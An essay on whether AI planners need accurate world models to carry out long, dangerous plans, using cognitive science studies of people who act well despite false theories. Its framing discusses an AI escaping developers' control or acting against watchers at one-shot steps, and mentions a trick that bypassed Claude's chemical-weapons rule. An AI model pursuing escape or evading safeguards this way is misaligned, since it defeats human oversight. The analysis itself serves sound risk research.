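# Long-horizon success with inaccurate mental models, and what it implies for AI planners

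## The claim that dangerous planning needs an accurate world model

A mental model is a person's beliefs about how some part of the world behaves, which they use to predict what will happen and choose what to do. The equivalent in an AI system is a world model, which is whatever in the system predicts what will happen next, given an action. People's mental models are often crude and partly false, yet people and organisations sometimes reach goals that are years away.

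AI researchers disagree about whether an AI could also carry out long plans with an inaccurate world model. This matters because some of the plans that worry them are long. An AI trying to escape its developers' control, for example, would have to get many things right in succession. The accuracy requirement is the claim that an AI needs a highly accurate world model before it can carry out long, dangerous plans. If the claim is true and today's systems lack such a model, the danger is further off than it might look.

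### A small-scale model in the head, and a reply

The idea that thinking relies on models is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) described a thinker as translating an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasoning from those symbols to new ones, and then translating the result back into the world, as when an engineer builds a bridge from a design. Craik compared this with Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to trace the height of the tide at a port. The machine works because its parts relate to one another as the parts of the tide do, in the respects that matter for the prediction, even though it looks nothing like the sea.

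Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. For example, people can learn that a bridge is too weak for a train without sending one over it. Craik also thought that any working model, being a kind of analogy, must break down somewhere, because it will have properties that the real process lacks or lack some that the process has. So a model can be false in many ways and still be useful, as long as its errors don't affect the task it is used for.

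Early AI research adopted a demanding version of Craik's picture, in which programs built a symbolic description of their surroundings and planned inside it before acting. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, thought this effort was misplaced. "The world is its own best model," he wrote, since it is always up to date and contains every detail. "The trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough." His 1991 essay *Intelligence without Representation* is the usual citation for this position.

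His robot Allen, for example, got around a room without a map of it. Its lowest layer of control treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer obstacles, and moved the robot in the direction of the summed forces. A second layer made the robot wander, choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so. A third picked out distant places and steered towards them. Because the lower layers kept pushing the robot off course, the third layer also measured how far the robot had travelled and sent corrections down to them.

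Brooks's robots relied on feedback, meaning information about the results of one's own actions that arrives in time to change the plan. Allen could tolerate an error about a chair because the next sonar echo would correct it a moment later. Craik's engineer gets no such information, or gets it too late, when the train is already on the bridge. Much of the later argument about AI planners concerns whether a planner carrying out a long plan is closer to Allen's position or the engineer's.

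Researchers use "world model" for many different things and do not agree on a definition, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory complain in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Like Craik, Zhu stresses that a model need only capture what serves its purpose. By this definition, even a large language model, a program that learns by predicting the next piece of a text, may have a world model of a sort. Its training texts describe many actions and their consequences, and it has to learn some of this to predict the texts well. A language-model agent is such a program running in a loop, taking actions (running code, searching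 the web, sending messages) and receiving the results.

### Accuracy, coverage and coherence

People who call a mental model "good" or "bad" tend not to separate its *accuracy*, *coverage* and *coherence*. For example, a woman who gets around her city by bus has an accurate model of the network if its predictions come true, such as when she expects the number 9 at ten past eight and it comes. Her model has coverage if it includes the parts of the network she will need. She may be right about every bus she takes to work but not know what runs after midnight. Her model is coherent if its parts are consistent with one another. It would be incoherent if she believed that the 9 stops at the hospital, that the library is next door to the hospital, and that no bus goes near the library. She may hold all three beliefs because she has never had reason to compare them.

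In practice, a model's coherence and its accuracy don't always go together. A visitor who holds the street map upside down has a coherent model of the whole city, but nearly every turn they plan with it is wrong. The commuter with the muddled library has an accurate model for any ordinary morning. Her muddle starts to cause her trouble when the 9 is cancelled and she has to work out another way.

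Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes a similar case, in which researchers at Harvard and MIT tested a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they closed 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. The model had learned a patchwork of corner-by-corner guesses, some of which conflicted, rather than a consistent street map that would have let it route around the closures. Its directions had been accurate despite this incoherence, which no test on open streets would have revealed.

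A model may also be fundamentally wrong. A naive theory, or folk theory, is an untaught everyday explanation of how something works, and it is often false. Someone who thinks the sun circles the earth can still tell the time from a shadow, but the error would matter much more to someone launching a probe to Mars.

### The argument, premise by premise

A long-horizon goal is one that takes many dependent steps, so that early errors can spoil later ones. The case for the accuracy requirement starts from there:

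1. Long plans compound errors.
2. Only an accurate world model keeps the errors small enough.
3. Today's language-model agents have patchy world models.
4. So they cannot yet carry out long, dangerous plans.

Simple arithmetic supports premise 1. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and the planner gets each one right 99% of the time, independently. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. Errors also compound inside the world model when it predicts far ahead, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists this among the field's open challenges. Hardly anyone disputes the premise, although the calculation leaves out the detours that real plans usually have.

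Premise 2 is much more contestable, because a planner can get from 99% to 99.9% in two ways. It can acquire a better model and make a tenth as many mistakes, or it can keep making the same mistakes but notice and repair nine out of ten of them before moving on. Either way, the result is the same 90%. So the "only" in premise 2 holds where the planner gets no useful feedback, but looks doubtful where it does.

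The strongest statement of premise 2 comes from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) states that to achieve long-horizon goals, even with a high failure rate, an agent "must have learned a highly accurate world model". This claim rests on a theorem about agents that perform well across a wide range of goals, so the theorem would not cover an agent that could carry out one long plan and little else. The plain-language summary, *General agents need world models*, says "there is no capability without understanding". It argues that an agent can no more do a task without an accurate model of it than a person can play chess without a mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent. It adds that this limits what agents can do in messy real-world settings, where an accurate model may be prohibitively hard to learn.

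The best-known advocate of premise 3 is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025). He defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of things in some part of the world, and he argues that language models lack them. In his main example, a chatbot can correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight in chess, and then make that very move in the middle of a game. Ordinary chess software records where each piece stands and updates the record after each move. Marcus says the chatbot instead continues familiar sequences of moves and gets lost once the game leaves them. He also cites a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop, announced that it would drop its discount codes, and was offering them again within days.

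Marcus drew his examples from systems such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which newer models have long since replaced, but similar chess failures are still reported. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog note by jonathan (2026), reports that on a benchmark called ChessBench, language models play "barely at the novice level" and still make illegal moves. This is thin evidence (Claude wrote the note's summary), and chess from memory is an odd test of an agent. An agent that can run code can keep the board in a file and check it before each move, which is roughly what Brooks advised.

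The best-known advocates of premises 2 and 3 also mean different things by "world model". Marcus writes that world models are not always fully accurate or complete and need not be, but that they need to be trustworthy, and that "stability, even in the light of imperfection, is key". He is mostly asking for coherence. Richens and colleagues use the term for an approximation, with bounded error, to the function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. In a footnote, Marcus calls their work interesting but doubts that such functions will be enough for human-level AI. A language model could therefore lack a world model in his sense and have a serviceable one in theirs. Combining his premise 3 with their premise 2 changes the meaning of the term partway through the argument.

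It is also unclear how much tidier people are. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a reply to criticisms by Marcus, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that humans have world models only in the sense that their messy patterns of thought, when they work well, approximate the formal ideal.

None of these writers draws the reassuring conclusion in line 4. Richens and colleagues come nearest, holding that agents can be reliably capable only in domains whose workings someone can feasibly learn. Elsewhere, they say, an agent will have to learn as it goes, no faster than it can interact with its surroundings. Marcus thinks the missing models make AI *more* dangerous. He cites a rule in Claude's instructions against helping people make chemical weapons, which a simple trick got around. He thinks the trick worked because the system cannot connect the words of the rule to any model of biology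 or of the conversation it is in.

David Manheim reaches a similar conclusion in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a post from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. He argues that people are often wrong about the world, but usually in coherent ways, and they know when they are guessing. A language model switches between partial models without marking the change, as an improvising actor switches characters. Manheim attributes invented citations, self-contradiction and susceptibility to manipulation to this switching. When a reader asked whether this meant that language models have no world model, he replied that they have many implicit ones, which he called "a bunch of fragments". He considers this incoherence part of why AI is unsafe.

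Marcus and Manheim worry about a system that does harm because it misunderstands, which it can do without a long plan. The accuracy requirement applies to a system that competently pursues a harmful goal over many steps. Patchy world models could make the first danger worse and delay the second, so someone can consistently accept everything Marcus says about language models and still find line 4 plausible.

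### The objection from history, and three strengths of the claim

People have reached distant and ambitious goals with crude or partly false mental models. The conquistadors, for example, began with very little data about the world they were entering, according to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. An AI may therefore also be able to reach such goals with a poor model.

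The obvious worry about this objection is selection of successes, the error of judging a method by those who succeeded with it without counting those who failed. How serious this worry is depends on which of three versions of the accuracy requirement the objection is meant to refute, and people who argue about the requirement often shift between them.

The strict version of the claim is that no long, dangerous plan succeeds without an accurate world model. A single sound counterexample would refute it, however many other plans based on inaccurate models had failed, but it is hard to agree on what counts as a counterexample. Craik's point that a model can be false outside its job lets a defender reply that the successful planner's model must have been accurate where it mattered. If every success is taken as proof of this, the strict version becomes true by definition. It is then useless for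 forecasting, because nobody could say in advance which of an AI's many errors would matter.

A weaker version of the claim is that an accurate world model greatly raises the odds of success. Testing this version requires evidence about failures as well as successes, ideally including people who attempted the same thing with better models. Even if it is right, it is less reassuring than it seems, because a planner with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

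That sum assumes that the planner can try again after a failed attempt. The third version of the claim is that a planner needs an accurate model only where it can't try again. Richens and colleagues mention the same condition when they discuss animals that had to solve a task without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death", and so had to be competent from the start. Most long plans include both kinds of step. A company can withdraw a bad product and launch another, but it can't easily recover from bankruptcy. An AI system acting against people who are watching it might get plenty of harmless practice at the early steps but only one chance at the step that exposes it. On this version, a plan's length matters less than how many of its steps allow only one attempt, like Craik's bridge, and how well the planner must understand those steps.

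## Studies of individuals who hold false theories and still act well

Experiments can test Craik's idea that a model can be false in many ways and still be useful. Typically, a researcher asks people how a familiar thing works, gets badly wrong answers, and then observes how well those people handle it.

### Curved tubes and dropped balls

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, showed students drawings of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it leaves each one. Nothing pushes the ball sideways once it is out, so it moves in a straight line. Many students drew it continuing to curve, as though it had kept some of the tube's bend.

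Michael McCloskey found a similar error in people's predictions about a ball dropped by someone walking. The ball keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of where the walker let go. In the version he described in *Scientific American* in 1983, 45% of students knew this, 49% thought the ball would fall straight down, and 6% thought it would land behind. He concluded that people develop a naive theory of motion from everyday experience, and that this theory is much the same from person to person and resembles one scholars held before Newton. Physics courses often fail to correct it, because students reinterpret what they are taught to fit what they already believe.

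The education researcher Andrea diSessa disagreed with McCloskey that people's inaccurate physics forms a coherent theory. He thought people have a loose collection of fragments, and that surface features of a situation determine which one they use. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, leaned towards McCloskey based on his own interviews about thermostats, but granted that the word "theory" may suggest more consistency than people's beliefs have. When Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12, the preschoolers did as well as college students and the school-aged children did worse. That would make sense if children construct the false theory as they grow up and some later abandon it.

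The error can also shrink when people have to act. The experiment in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reproduced the usual mistake, but accuracy rose when people had to catch a real ball as it came out of the tube. But when McCloskey had students walk across a room and drop a ball onto a target on the floor, many of those without physics training let go directly above the target, as if the ball would fall straight down, and so overshot. Practice is one plausible reason for the difference, since most people have caught many balls but few have tried to drop one onto a target while walking.

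### Wrong, or only noisy?

Some psychologists doubt that the physics people rely on is false. In *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013), Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people predict physical events by running a rough mental simulation, much like the physics software in a video game. The simulation follows roughly correct mechanics but starts from an uncertain impression of where everything is. They showed people pictures of block towers and asked how likely each was to fall. Their computer model shifted the blocks by small random amounts, worked out whether the tower would fall, and repeated this many times. Its estimates matched people's judgements closely, and better than an exact simulation did. Some stable towers looked precarious to people, and the noisy model also gave them a high chance of falling. On this account, people's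 errors come from imprecise information rather than a false law of motion.

The tower experiments don't explain why students draw curved paths, a problem that Kevin Smith, Battaglia and Edward Vul studied in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* (2018). They used a ball that swings on a string until someone cuts it. When people drew the path the ball would take, they were often wrong, in ways that varied from person to person. When the same people had to catch the ball, or choose when to release it to hit a target, their choices fitted correct physics with some uncertainty added. Because the ball moved the same way in every task, Smith and colleagues concluded that drawing and acting rely on different systems of knowledge.

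That conclusion fits the experiment with the real ball and the tube, but it fits poorly with McCloskey's walkers, who made errors even while acting. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had already argued, in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), that the case for accurate mental simulation depends on which tasks researchers choose to report. People reliably misjudge some simple physical set-ups, such as weights on a balance beam, which a simulation with the right mechanics should handle. So "noisy but correct" probably describes some of what people do with moving objects, but it is hard to predict which part.

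### What ball-catchers believe about their own eyes

Catching a ball is a cleaner case because researchers have a detailed, well-supported account of how people do it. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied balls thrown straight towards the catcher, who must decide whether to run forwards, backwards or stay put. The useful cue is the angle of the catcher's gaze above the horizontal as they follow the ball.

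Suppose the ball is thrown from the catcher's eye level, the catcher is already standing where it will return to that height, and there is no air resistance. The ball approaches at horizontal speed *v* and takes *T* seconds to arrive. After *t* seconds its height above the eye is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the gaze angle is the height divided by the distance, or *gt*/(2*v*). The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate, and the angle keeps rising until the catch, but more and more slowly.

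A catcher's angle of gaze to a fly ball starts to fall before the ball comes down if it is going to drop short, and climbs faster and faster if it is going overhead. Catchers run at whatever speed keeps the angle climbing at a slowing rate, which brings them to the right place at the same moment as the ball, although they never work out where that place is. Brooks's robot Allen got around a room in much the same way, correcting small errors as it went instead of computing a route.

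Hardly anyone can describe how they use gaze angle to catch a ball. Reed and colleagues asked 18 young adults, all of whom considered themselves above average at ball games, how they knew which way to run. Only one mentioned gaze angle, and he was a physics graduate student who was working the answer out on the spot and got the details wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they looked for the top of the ball's flight and ran forwards if it was nearer to the thrower than to them. They can't be doing this, because a person facing the ball sees nothing special happen at the top of its flight, and catchers set off in the right direction before the ball gets there.

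In a second experiment, the researchers explained gaze angle to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. The students scored up to 98% on some throws but only 28% on the ball caught at eye level, the throw that shows the pattern catchers rely on. Most thought their gaze would rise and then fall because the ball does. They were as confident of this as of their correct answers, and skilled players did no better than people who rarely played.

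Because imagining a catch may be too unlike making one, nine more students caught real balls while paying attention to their gaze, then chose from seven descriptions of how it had moved. Film of each student's best eye-level catch showed the gaze angle rising throughout. One student chose the right description, six said that the angle rose and then stayed constant, and two said that it dropped dramatically at the last moment. The six weren't far off, since the angle rises only a little towards the end. Reed and colleagues reply that catchers in earlier work had responded to changes at much steeper angles, so this rise should have been detectable. With nine people the point remains arguable, but it's hard to explain away the two who reported a drop when their gaze had kept rising.

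Another objection is that catchers may be consciously using some cue that correlates with gaze angle. Reed and colleagues reply that any such cue would be so closely tied to gaze angle that anyone aware of it could easily work out how their gaze moves. In any case, the theory most people gave would not work, because someone who ran so that their gaze rose and then fell would never catch the ball.

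These results support a distinction between a person's *stated theory*, the explanation they give when asked, and their *action-guiding predictions*, the expectations that control what they do. The stated theory can be false while the predictions are good. Marcus's chess example shows the reverse, since a chatbot explained the rule about the queen correctly and then broke it. Interviews alone are therefore a poor test of whether a person or an AI system can act well.

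### Zips, toilets and the feeling of understanding

People often have no theory of how a mechanism works and don't notice. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things like zips and toilets. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated themselves on 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta.

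Later work has raised doubts about the usual explanation for the fall in ratings, which is that people discover gaps in what they know about zips by trying to explain one. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then re-rate all six. The ratings also fell for the five devices they hadn't explained. In later experiments, people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This looks more like a general loss of confidence than the discovery of a particular gap.

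Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* found that the humbling effect partly lasted a week. Wilson also raises the possibility of regression to the mean, in which extreme first ratings move towards the average when people answer again. People in Meyers and colleagues' control group, who only copied out a text, also lowered their ratings, though by less, so part of the original effect probably comes from asking people to rate themselves twice.

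People who can't explain how a zip works can use it as well as anyone, because its designers have dealt with the mechanism and left the user one thing to pull. That may be why people feel that they understand it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while struggling to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. The comparison with pasta also supports this, since people judge their grasp of procedures fairly well, and procedures are what they use.

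### The thermostat as a tap

A catcher's false theory does no harm because they don't use it to catch. People have no reflexes for setting a thermostat, so a false theory can affect how they set it.

The thermostats Kempton studied are switches. They turn the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace always runs at one speed. Kempton called this account the feedback theory. Many people instead hold what he called the valve theory, in which the dial works like a tap, and turning it further makes more heat flow. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared it to stepping on a car's gas pedal. He had heard his parents' furnace switching on and off at night, but he thought this was because theirs was a more sophisticated kind of device.

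Of the 12 people in Kempton's focused interviews, two gave the valve theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. He combined this with two other small surveys. In one, 62% of residents questioned in 38 new Welsh houses said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. In the other, 24% to 46% of 43 Massachusetts college students, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand, would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted. From these results, he estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, though he more or less acknowledged that this was a guess from thin data.

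The valve theory correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel, but for the wrong reason. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside. If it is 35°F outside, the difference is 30 degrees for a house at 65°F and 20 degrees for a house at 55°F, so the cooler house loses heat about a third more slowly. Over a full day and night the furnace replaces the heat the house loses, so the cooler hours save fuel even after counting the fuel used to warm the house up again. Someone who thinks of the dial as a valve goes directly to the right policy of turning it down at night.

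The husband of one of Kempton's informants understood correctly how a thermostat works, but he wrongly argued that reheating the house and everything in it from 55°F to 65°F would take more fuel than leaving it at 65°F all night. His model of the thermostat didn't cover heat loss.

The valve theory also implies that people should turn the dial up when the weather gets colder. This helps in many houses because the outlying rooms cool down in cold weather, though the feedback theory makes it seem pointless. The valve theory's prediction that a higher setting warms the house faster is false, since the furnace has only one speed. But Kempton points out that a person coming in from the cold still feels chilly when the air reaches its normal temperature, because the walls and furniture are cold, so overshooting that temperature for a while makes them comfortable sooner.

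People who hold the valve theory waste energy when they forget to turn the dial back down and the furnace overheats the house. The theory also makes them adjust the dial more often. Automatic recorders in 26 New Jersey townhouses showed that one household adjusted the dial at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake, with settings from 61°F to 85°F over two years. Kempton suspected that the residents held the valve theory, but he couldn't interview them, and a couple who disagreed about the temperature might have produced the same record.

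Kempton thought that converting everyone to the simple feedback theory might save a little of the fuel wasted when people forget to turn the dial back down, but could waste much more if people then saw no reason to turn the heat down at night. His evidence doesn't quite establish this, because nobody compared the fuel bills of people with different theories. The husband's mistake also doesn't follow from the feedback theory, and a believer in the valve theory could make it too by supposing that the morning reheat needs the valve wide open. The case does show that a false account of a device can give the right answer on a decision that matters for the fuel bill. Kempton estimated that Americans, whatever theories they held, were saving about $5 billion a year because they had changed how they set their thermostats since the 1973 oil embargo.

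How well the valve theory works also depends on the equipment. In some homes with a heat pump, turning the dial far up switches on an electric backup heater that costs much more to run.

### The canoe that stays still

Navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia traditionally sail between small islands without charts or instruments, sometimes spending days out of sight of land. *East Is a Big Bird* (1970), the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's study of Puluwat atoll, describes their methods, as does *We, the Navigators* (1972) by David Lewis, who sailed with some of them. The navigators steer by the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set. To track their progress, they pick a reference island to one side of the route, usually too far away to see. In their system, *etak*, the canoe stays still and the islands move. The destination comes towards the canoe, and the reference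 island slides backwards along the horizon from one star point to the next. Each shift is a stage of the voyage.

The navigators know that islands don't drift. The etak picture works because a bearing depends only on where the island is relative to the canoe. Write *C* for the canoe's starting position, *R* for the reference island's position and *v* for the canoe's velocity. After time *t*, a chart puts the canoe at *C* + *vt* and the island at *R*, so the line from canoe to island is *R* − *C* − *vt*. In etak, the canoe stays at *C* and the island moves to *R* − *vt*, so the line between them is again *R* − *C* − *vt*. Every bearing and distance is therefore the same, and the island passes under the star points in the same order. Etak's only error is about which of the two is moving over the seabed, and none of the navigator's decisions depends on that.

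For example, on a 100-mile route with a reference island 50 miles to the side of its midpoint, the island lies 45 degrees forward of directly sideways at the start and 45 degrees behind at the end. If the 32 star points were evenly spaced around the horizon, the voyage would have eight stages, each about 17 miles long at either end of the route and about 10 in the middle. The real star points are unevenly spaced, but the navigator doesn't need to know the mileage, only which star the island should be under by now.

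That still requires judging speed and current, and a bad judgement puts the unseen island under the wrong star. Etak can't correct the mistake, but seabirds can help near the end of the voyage. Some fish up to about 20 miles from land by day and fly home at dusk, which makes a small island much easier to find.

Etak is also less convenient for questions that don't come up on a voyage, because its only viewpoint is the canoe. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studies cognition, argued in *Understanding Micronesian Navigation* (1983) that Western writers had misread etak by assuming that the navigator looks down on a chart in his head. He cited an exchange in Lewis's book in which Lewis drew a diagram that located an island where bearings from two other islands crossed. A navigator named Beiong found the diagram very hard to follow, and eventually understood it by imagining himself sailing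 the route between those two islands in both directions at once.

### How long the predictions have to hold

In Reed and colleagues' catching trials, the ball was in the air for about a second, and the catcher could correct course for most of that time. A household finds out fairly soon whether the room is warm, but the fuel bill arrives much later and combines the cost of many decisions, which may be part of why the valve theory survives. Carolinian voyages can last for days, but the navigators mostly sail known routes whose star bearings they learned from their teachers. The evidence also somewhat overrepresents successful navigators, since those who missed their island and never came back couldn't teach their methods or describe them to anthropologists.

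None of these people was trying to do something new over months or years, with early mistakes that might stay hidden until the end. Their cases are good evidence that someone with a false explanation can still act well, but weak evidence about long-horizon goals. Experiments in which people run simulated factories come a little closer, because the effects of a decision can take several steps to appear.

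## Experiments on controlling complex systems and improving tools

### A sugar factory that players could run but not describe

In the early 1980s, the Oxford psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent put people in charge of a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, the player chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory made, and tried to bring output to a target of 9,000 tons and keep it there. Players did not know that a single equation ran the factory:

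*P*<sub>t</sub> = 2*W*<sub>t</sub> − *P*<sub>t−1</sub>

Here *P*<sub>t</sub> is this turn's output in thousands of tons, *P*<sub>t−1</sub> is the previous turn's, and *W*<sub>t</sub> is the workforce in hundreds. Output and workforce can only take whole values from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also randomly raised or lowered the output by 1,000 tons.

The minus sign makes the factory hard to control. A workforce of 900 holds output at 9,000 tons if it is already there, but if the last output was 6,000 tons, the same 900 workers produce 12,000. If the workforce stays at 900, output then alternates between 6,000 and 12,000. The right workforce, in hundreds, is the average of the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons. Here that is 7.5, or 700 to 800 workers. Someone who knew this rule would land within 1,000 tons of the target about five times in six, and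 the random steps would cause the misses.

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling complex systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked through what they were doing as they played. Better players tended to give worse answers, although this pattern was weak. Many researchers took these results as evidence that people have a separate way of learning that produces knowledge they can't put into words.

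Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. Good players reach the target early and stay near it, so they meet the same few situations repeatedly, while bad players stray over the factory's whole range. The written questions covered that whole range, asking, for example, what would happen if a factory with 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons took on 900 workers. On this account, good players have a mental model that is accurate near the target but has little coverage elsewhere, and the results can be explained without a second kind of learning.

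Their evidence for this is mixed. In their first experiment, 38 students in Bonn played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who met more distinct situations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37), as the explanation predicts. In a second experiment, some players got a new target in each block so that they would see more of the factory. They did see more of it, but they answered fewer questions correctly than players with a constant target, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7.

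The Bonn students were also not very good at running the factory. In the first experiment they were on target for between 7 and 8 of the 30 turns in the first block and about 9 in the second, a gain small enough to be due to chance. They answered about 5 of the 12 questions correctly, and guessing would have given about 3. So they had a little skill and a little knowledge, a less striking result than the skill without understanding that the sugar factory became known for.

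### Wheels that got faster while understanding stayed flat

People can also do well at tasks they don't understand by copying others. Some anthropologists think traditional societies developed such good bows and kayaks this way, with each generation keeping the small changes that happened to work, whether or not anybody knew why. Other researchers give more of the credit to people's ability to reason about causes.

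Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the copying account in 2019 with a wheel that rolled on its axle down a pair of sloping rails about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible configurations. Participants had to make it descend as fast as possible.

The descent time depends on the wheel's moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The moment of inertia, *I*, measures how hard the wheel is to set spinning, and it grows as the weights move away from the axle. A balanced wheel of mass *m* with an axle of radius *r*, rolling from rest without slipping, has reached a speed of √(2*gh* / (1 + *I*/*mr*²)) after dropping a height *h*, so a larger *I* makes it slower. If the centre of mass starts above the axle and on the downhill side, it falls as the wheel begins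 to turn, which makes the wheel accelerate faster at the start. There is a trade-off between the two factors, because shifting the centre of mass off the axle means moving at least one weight outwards, which raises the moment of inertia.

Derex and colleagues arranged French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials and saw the speed of every wheel they tried. The next student in the chain received the last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed on a student's final trial rose from 124 metres per hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum.

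After their five trials, the students judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students in the chains and 4.5 for the fifth, while guessing would give 3.3. The wheels had improved a lot, but the students' understanding hadn't measurably improved. The statistical uncertainty allows for a rise of up to a quarter of a point per student, or about one point over a whole chain, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

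In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next one, completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". This had no clear effect on speed and little effect on understanding. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 18 an irrelevant one and 6 one that covered both factors. Students told about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the inertia questions and worse on the others, probably because they had seldom seen an unbalanced wheel run. Students who inherited a centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern. A half-true theory therefore narrowed what people tried, and so what they could learn. It did no overall harm here because there were only two factors, and better knowledge of one made up for worse knowledge of the other. With ten factors, knowing one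 well would not make up for missing the other nine.

People who doubt the copying account reply that learners don't tinker at random, and Derex and colleagues agree that theirs didn't. Even students with no theory mostly kept the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or in the upper, downhill quarter. So they had sensible intuitions about which of the 20,736 wheels were worth trying, and this must have sped up the improvement. François Osiurak and colleagues partially replicated the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021) and found that understanding rose along with the wheels' performance. They concluded that reasoning about mechanisms matters for improving tools.

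The two studies disagree about whether understanding grows, but a chain doesn't need much understanding to get close to the best wheel. Each student learned the true speed of every wheel from the track, so a student with a bad theory could lose a trial or two but couldn't mislead the chain for long. The experiment doesn't show how much copying contributed, because Derex and colleagues had no comparison group in which one person made all 25 trials.

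### The beer game

Managers rarely see the results of a decision within half a minute. In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Orders and deliveries both take time, so a player usually waits about four weeks for an order, and longer if the supplier has run out.

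Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 beer distribution games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. Customers wanted four cases a week until week 5, when demand rose to eight and stayed there. That single change set off large swings in every game. Stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then the beer arrived all at once. Weekly orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases. Teams spent about ten times as much as a benchmark in which all four positions followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

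The rule, which also described most players' behaviour fairly well, is

order = *D* + *α*(*S*′ − *S* − *βL*)

or zero if the result is negative. *D* is the demand the player expects, *S* is the stock on hand minus any unfilled orders, *L* is the beer they have ordered but not yet received, and *S*′ is the level they are aiming for. The fraction *α* is how much of the shortfall they try to make up each week. The fraction *β* is how much of the beer on its way they take into account.

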